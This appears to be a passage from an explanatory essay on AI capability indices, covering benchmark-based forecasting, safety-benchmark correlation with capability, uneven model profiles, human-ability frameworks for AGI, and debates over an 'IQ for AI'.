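A 17-point gap between models with equal index scores could arise even without a second dimension. The October round had only 11 tasks, so two or three unusual results can move an average a long way. The index is also imprecise. If the office tasks behaved like a benchmark with a slope of 4 in the paper's units, a difference of about 5 index points would be enough to separate 65 percent from 82 percent. Two models whose index scores are each uncertain by about 3 points could truly differ by nearly that much and still receive equal scores.

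Claudiness is another possible explanation, since office tasks have more in common with agentic benchmarks than with mathematics. But Fable 5.1 had no such advantage in October. Still, the comparison shows that a tie on the index is weak evidence that two models will be equally useful at a particular job.

### Forecasting with an index or with components

Forecasters can extend a capability index into the future even though individual benchmarks keep reaching their limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted its model without using release dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading systems rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the published scale. The paper's formula implies that time horizons double with every 0.19 units, so at this rate they would double about every four months.

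A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The analysis fitted the faster trend to leading models released up to June 2026. For September and October, that trend predicts scores of about 165 to 167, and GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the data, scored 166. One correct prediction over a few months is modest evidence that the trend can predict the scores of new models.

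Such forecasts can fail when the trend changes. In September 2024, a straight line through the earlier data would have underestimated the following year's progress, because forecasters could not have predicted from past scores that reasoning models were about to steepen the trend. If Burnham's contingent world is closer to the truth, the trend also depends on developers continuing to pay for improvement in every field at once.

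Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use several numbers per model instead of one. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they took about 100 public models, extracted a few principal components from their scores on standard benchmarks, and used these to predict performance on other tasks. Their approach has two steps:

component = *θ* × log(training computation) + *ν*

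performance on a new task = S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the components

*θ* and *ν* differ between model families because some developers get more capability out of the same computation. The weights in the second step are the same for every family, so forecasters can combine results from many companies' models without training any themselves. Ruan and co-workers reported that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks, and that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve.

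Later tests partly support this approach. Kearns found that principal components predicted a left-out task much better than model size did, and Zhu found that a few factors predicted hidden benchmarks slightly better than a single average did. Neither test shows that the weights will stay the same as models change. When Maimon and colleagues used factors from older models to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error at least tripled.

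Even with a correct forecast of the index, predicting scores on a particular benchmark requires estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and slope. These are hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, so the index helps least with the tests people most want to forecast. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, all the data come from the flat part of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

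### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A capability index can also be used to evaluate other benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and co-workers (2024) took the first principal component of models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and calculated how strongly each of a range of safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated highly. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the ordinary way and present the resulting rise in its "safety" scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. They argued that safety research should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

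The calculation is a useful check, because a safety benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a maths exam adds little information about them. But a property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that gives more accurate medical advice is safer for patients, even if its accuracy comes from general capability. A high correlation suggests that the property may need less special effort, but this is not certain. The scores may correlate only because developers improved capability and safety separately over the same years, so newer models scored higher on both. In that case, the scores might stop rising together if a developer stopped working on safety.

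A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good either, since a benchmark full of random errors would also have one. Zhu's predictive test could be adapted to help. A safety score would be measuring something that matters if adding it to the capability index improved predictions of an outcome outside the benchmarks, such as how often a deployed model helps with a crime.

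### When to use separate scores

A single score is enough for questions about large differences, such as whether the best models are improving faster than before, roughly how far one company is behind another, or which of several hundred models are worth a closer look. These uses require only a pattern of correlations that holds for the models in question, not a causal *g*.

Scores by subject are more informative than an overall score for choosing between similar models. Epoch AI now calculates its index separately for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company choosing by overall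 score would therefore have picked the model with the lower software score. But because each subject's scale is matched to the general one, the separate indices cannot show whether models are improving faster at maths than at software engineering.

Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an index score of 96, while LLaMA-13B, an older and smaller general-purpose model, has 100. The uncertainty on both scores is wide.

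Exceptions to a general capability index matter most for dangerous capabilities, because a regulator cares about those exceptions. A rule might cover every model more than one standard deviation above average on the index, or about one model in six. If scores follow bell curves, and skill at breaking into computer systems follows the index as closely as Zhu's economic benchmarks followed the average of the others, the rule would miss about 30 percent of the models in the top sixth for that skill. Many would fall just below the threshold, and a lower threshold would catch them but also cover many harmless models. But a developer who trained a middling model to attack computer systems could produce an exception far larger than past correlations would suggest.

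Testing the dangerous skill itself avoids this problem. Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, which, unlike its maths and software indices, includes benchmarks that are not part of its general index. Epoch AI can score a model on it if the model has enough cybersecurity results, even if it has taken too few other tests for a general score. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best model with downloadable weights scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A government that wants to know how long it has before anyone can download a model with a given level of hacking skill needs that figure, because the gap in general capability may be different.

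## Uneven profiles and the choice of tests

Suppose three AI systems take two tests. The first system scores 60 percent on one and 20 percent on the other, the second scores 70 and 25, and the third scores 80 and 30. Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the variance, even though every system scores far lower on the second test.

The correlation doesn't show this because calculating it starts with subtracting each test's average. Subtracting the averages of 70 and 25 leaves scores of −10, 0 and 10 on the first test and −5, 0 and 5 on the second. Adding 50 points to everyone's score on the second test would leave the correlation at 1. A capability index doesn't show it either, since it would give the second test a higher difficulty.

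We need a fixed standard, such as human performance, to judge whether a profile is uneven, because a test with low scores may be hard for everybody. If educated adults average 65 percent on both tests, the three systems are close to human level or above it on the first and far below it on the second. If adults average 65 percent on the first and 20 percent on the second, the systems do about as well as people on both. The correlation is the same in either case, so one factor can dominate among AI models even if their profile is very unlike a human one.

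### Unevenness in current models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

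From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures also include no human results for comparison. An engineer might find serving code much harder than watching a training run too, so the 54-point gap is weak evidence that the agents' profile differs from a person's.

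METR made a more direct comparison with people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) expanded METR's tests to include tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although some of their other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

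Training methods probably explain part of this. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. If every developer relies on it, all their models will have the same weakness, and a weakness that all models share to the same degree does not affect the correlations.

### Scoring models on human abilities

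*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It compares models with this standard on ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time.

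| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the plot of a film the user showed it the previous weekend. Both models lost points on retrieval because they often make things up. Newer models have overtaken both, so the totals describe AI in 2025.

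A factor analysis of these scores would have to leave out memory storage, the biggest weakness in the table. Both models scored 0 on it, so its scores have no variance, and calculating its correlation with another ability would mean dividing by zero.

Strengths can also hide weaknesses. If a programmer pastes a whole codebase into a model's context window (the text it can consider at once), the model will seem to remember the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

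In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to testing models only once, against a flat checklist with equal weights. A model that scored 90 percent on speed would earn 9 points towards general intelligence even if it could retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a model could reach 90 with no ability to store memories. They recommend reporting the whole profile.

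How far each model is from human level depends on how much we think each ability matters. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available outside memory storage, or 63 percent, and none for memory storage. If memory storage counted for 30 percent of the total and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 and GPT-4's from 27 to 21. But we can be confident that GPT-5 is the better model, because it scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

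*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with having a precise human standard and drawing on a century of test construction. However, the definition does not specify whether a model need only perform well when prompted. The paper adds that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but that adapting the tests and choosing the weights were separate decisions that researchers should disclose.

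A later paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), reuses the frontier model's scores and reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions. It matches on-the-spot reasoning with fluid reasoning, and general knowledge with comprehension-knowledge. These categories come from research on people. Researchers would need scores from many models to find out whether AI models' abilities group the same way.

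### How the choice of tests shapes the factor

A test that every model fails, such as memory storage here, can't be used to measure how abilities correlate, and neither can one that every model passes. Tests close to either extreme, like the saturated benchmarks discussed earlier, weaken the correlations.

When models score near the top of a benchmark, its correlations with other tests can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before, and an analyst might conclude that the general factor had weakened. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and models average 60 percent, with true differences that have a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the skill behind the benchmark correlates at 0.9 with another skill that is measured perfectly, the observed correlation will be 0.88. Now suppose later models average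 97 percent, and their true differences have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The error is then about 1.2 points, and the observed correlation drops to 0.57.

Faulty questions can cap scores well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If correct solutions fail on all of those tasks, even a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent. Good models would then have similar scores just below that level and seem weaker at coding than they are.

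Including many similar tests has the opposite effect and inflates the general factor. If five exam-style tests correlate with one another at 0.9, and one vision test correlates with each of them at 0.3, the first principal component captures 79 percent of the variance. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.88, less than the variance of a single test, so the usual rules would keep one factor.

If we add four more vision tests that correlate at 0.9 with one another and with the first vision test, and at 0.3 with the exams, the first component's share falls to 61 percent and the second captures 31 percent. The same AI models then appear to have two dimensions of ability instead of one. Most of the batteries in earlier sections contained few or no vision tests, so their single factors may partly reflect what researchers happened to measure.

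### What basic cognitive tasks add

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* shows how much a model's profile can change with the choice of tests. It found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, coding, instruction following, long documents and tool use. All ten loaded on the factor at 0.77 or more, and none mainly tested vision.

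The researchers then built NeuroCognition, a benchmark based on three tests that psychologists use with people, and gave it to ten models. The first test was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. It came in two versions, one with pictures and one with strings of letters, digits and symbols. With eight answers to choose from, guessing would score 12.5 percent.

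| | Symbols | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 10% |

These models did much worse on the pictures than on the symbols, the reverse of the human pattern. Qwen3-VL, the best of the ten models on pictures, solved only 49 percent. The human figures are rough, because only nine people tried the symbol version and the picture score comes from an earlier study, but the reversal is too large for that alone to explain. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better.

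In the second test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for opening boxes that cannot contain one. People scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them. The models always had the full list, but on the hard picture version GPT-5 scored 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost zero.

The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember information, while language models struggle to use information they already have. The weaker models' errors suggest a simpler explanation. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 144 guesses per game, on average 83 named boxes that did not exist and 44 were unreadable. It scored 0.87 on the hard text version. Its main problem was probably reading the picture or giving a valid position, and its working memory may have been fine.

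The models did best on the third test, card sorting, with more of them reaching the human range than on the other two tests. The player must match cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and notice when the rule changes.

Models' average NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, so the two averages ranked the models in largely the same order. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It might measure something that standard benchmarks miss, but with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, but that figure covers only six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored three times as high as any other model on ARC-AGI 2.

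### When the same score means different things

Comparing people with machines on a test assumes measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. We can add a term to the one-factor model to make this precise:

score = *b* + *a* × *F* + *s*

The new term, *b*, is the expected score of someone whose ability, *F*, is at the human average. For a fair comparison, both *b* and the loading, *a*, must be the same for people and machines.

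Suppose *a* is 10 for both groups, but *b* is 50 for people and 70 for AI models, because the models were trained on similar questions. A person who scores 70 is then two standard deviations above the human average, but a model with the same score is average. The correlations between tests would not reveal the problem, because they do not depend on *b*.

Human tests rely on facts about people that may not hold for machines. Repeating a list of digits is hard for us because we forget them, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results*, by a former clinical psychologist, makes this objection to reports that ChatGPT has a high IQ. It also says that IQ tests are designed for people who have not seen the questions before, whereas models may have trained on them. Rephrasing the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, helps to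 detect memorised answers, but repeating digits would still not test a model's memory.

NeuroCognition also provides evidence against invariance. When people had to write the answers to the symbol puzzles instead of choosing from a list, their average score barely changed, from 43 to 44 percent. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 56 to 39 percent and raised GPT-5's from 54 to about 60 percent. The researchers also ranked the task versions by difficulty for each test-taker. The rankings were mostly similar from person to person, and those for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human rankings about as closely. For the other eight models, the rankings were unrelated to the human ones or tended to be the reverse.

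If a test were invariant, the versions that are harder for people should generally be harder for machines of similar ability. To check this properly, researchers would give the same questions to large groups of people and models, match people with models by total score, and look for questions that are much easier for one group. The same check would be useful for comparing AI models with each other, since some have had more practice with a given type of test than others.

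### The dispute over an "IQ for AI"

The 2023 essay *There is no IQ for AI* argues that many people reason as if AI had an IQ, even though they would deny believing it. They expect AI to pass recognisable levels, such as a dog's, and to cause alarming but survivable incidents before it becomes truly dangerous. The essay objects that AI abilities have always arrived in the wrong order. Computers mastered chess long before they could write, and models that wrote good essays could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous". It also argues that AI skills lack the well-replicated correlations that make human IQ useful.

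Commenters disputed the claim about correlations. Some cited new studies that found a general factor in language models. Others thought a positive manifold was almost inevitable, because larger models with more data do better at most things. But one of them agreed that we could not use correlations among existing models to predict the order in which new abilities will appear.

Both sides can be partly right because the order in which abilities reach human level depends on their levels, which correlations do not measure. The three systems at the start of this section have perfectly correlated scores, yet if human level is 65 percent on both tests, the second system has already passed it on one and is 40 points short on the other. The factor studies in earlier sections contradict the essay's claim that the skills of AI models do not correlate, but the essay's examples of strange orderings are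 still good evidence of uneven profiles.

Another objection is that one scale cannot rank very different kinds of minds. The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says that nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in a line from least to most intelligent. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replies to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued for treating intelligence as a fairly general faculty. It imagines a "football quotient" based on football skills and asks whether GPT-4 or a trained monkey is better at the game. Such a number could be very useful for comparing human players but meaningless for a language model without a body.

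A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replies that the narrow view of AI made sense five years earlier but fits modern models less and less. The commenter argues that these models improved mostly through larger size and more data, without developers having to add abilities one field at a time, and that future models might write the code for football-playing robots. This is a good reason to expect one scale to work fairly well for comparing large language models, which share much of their design and training data, but a much weaker reason to put them on the same scale as people or self-driving cars.

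The dispute also affects how much warning we can expect before AI becomes dangerous. One reader of *There is no IQ for AI* argued that a strong general factor should make us less confident of getting any. If dangerous skills are closely correlated, a model that has one will probably have the others too, so we are less likely to see one appear before the rest. But even perfectly correlated skills can become dangerous at different times. If each skill in the opening example became dangerous at 60 percent, the first system would already have reached that level on one skill while scoring only 20 percent on the other. To estimate how much warning we will get, we would need to know how far models are from the dangerous level of each skill and how fast they are approaching it.
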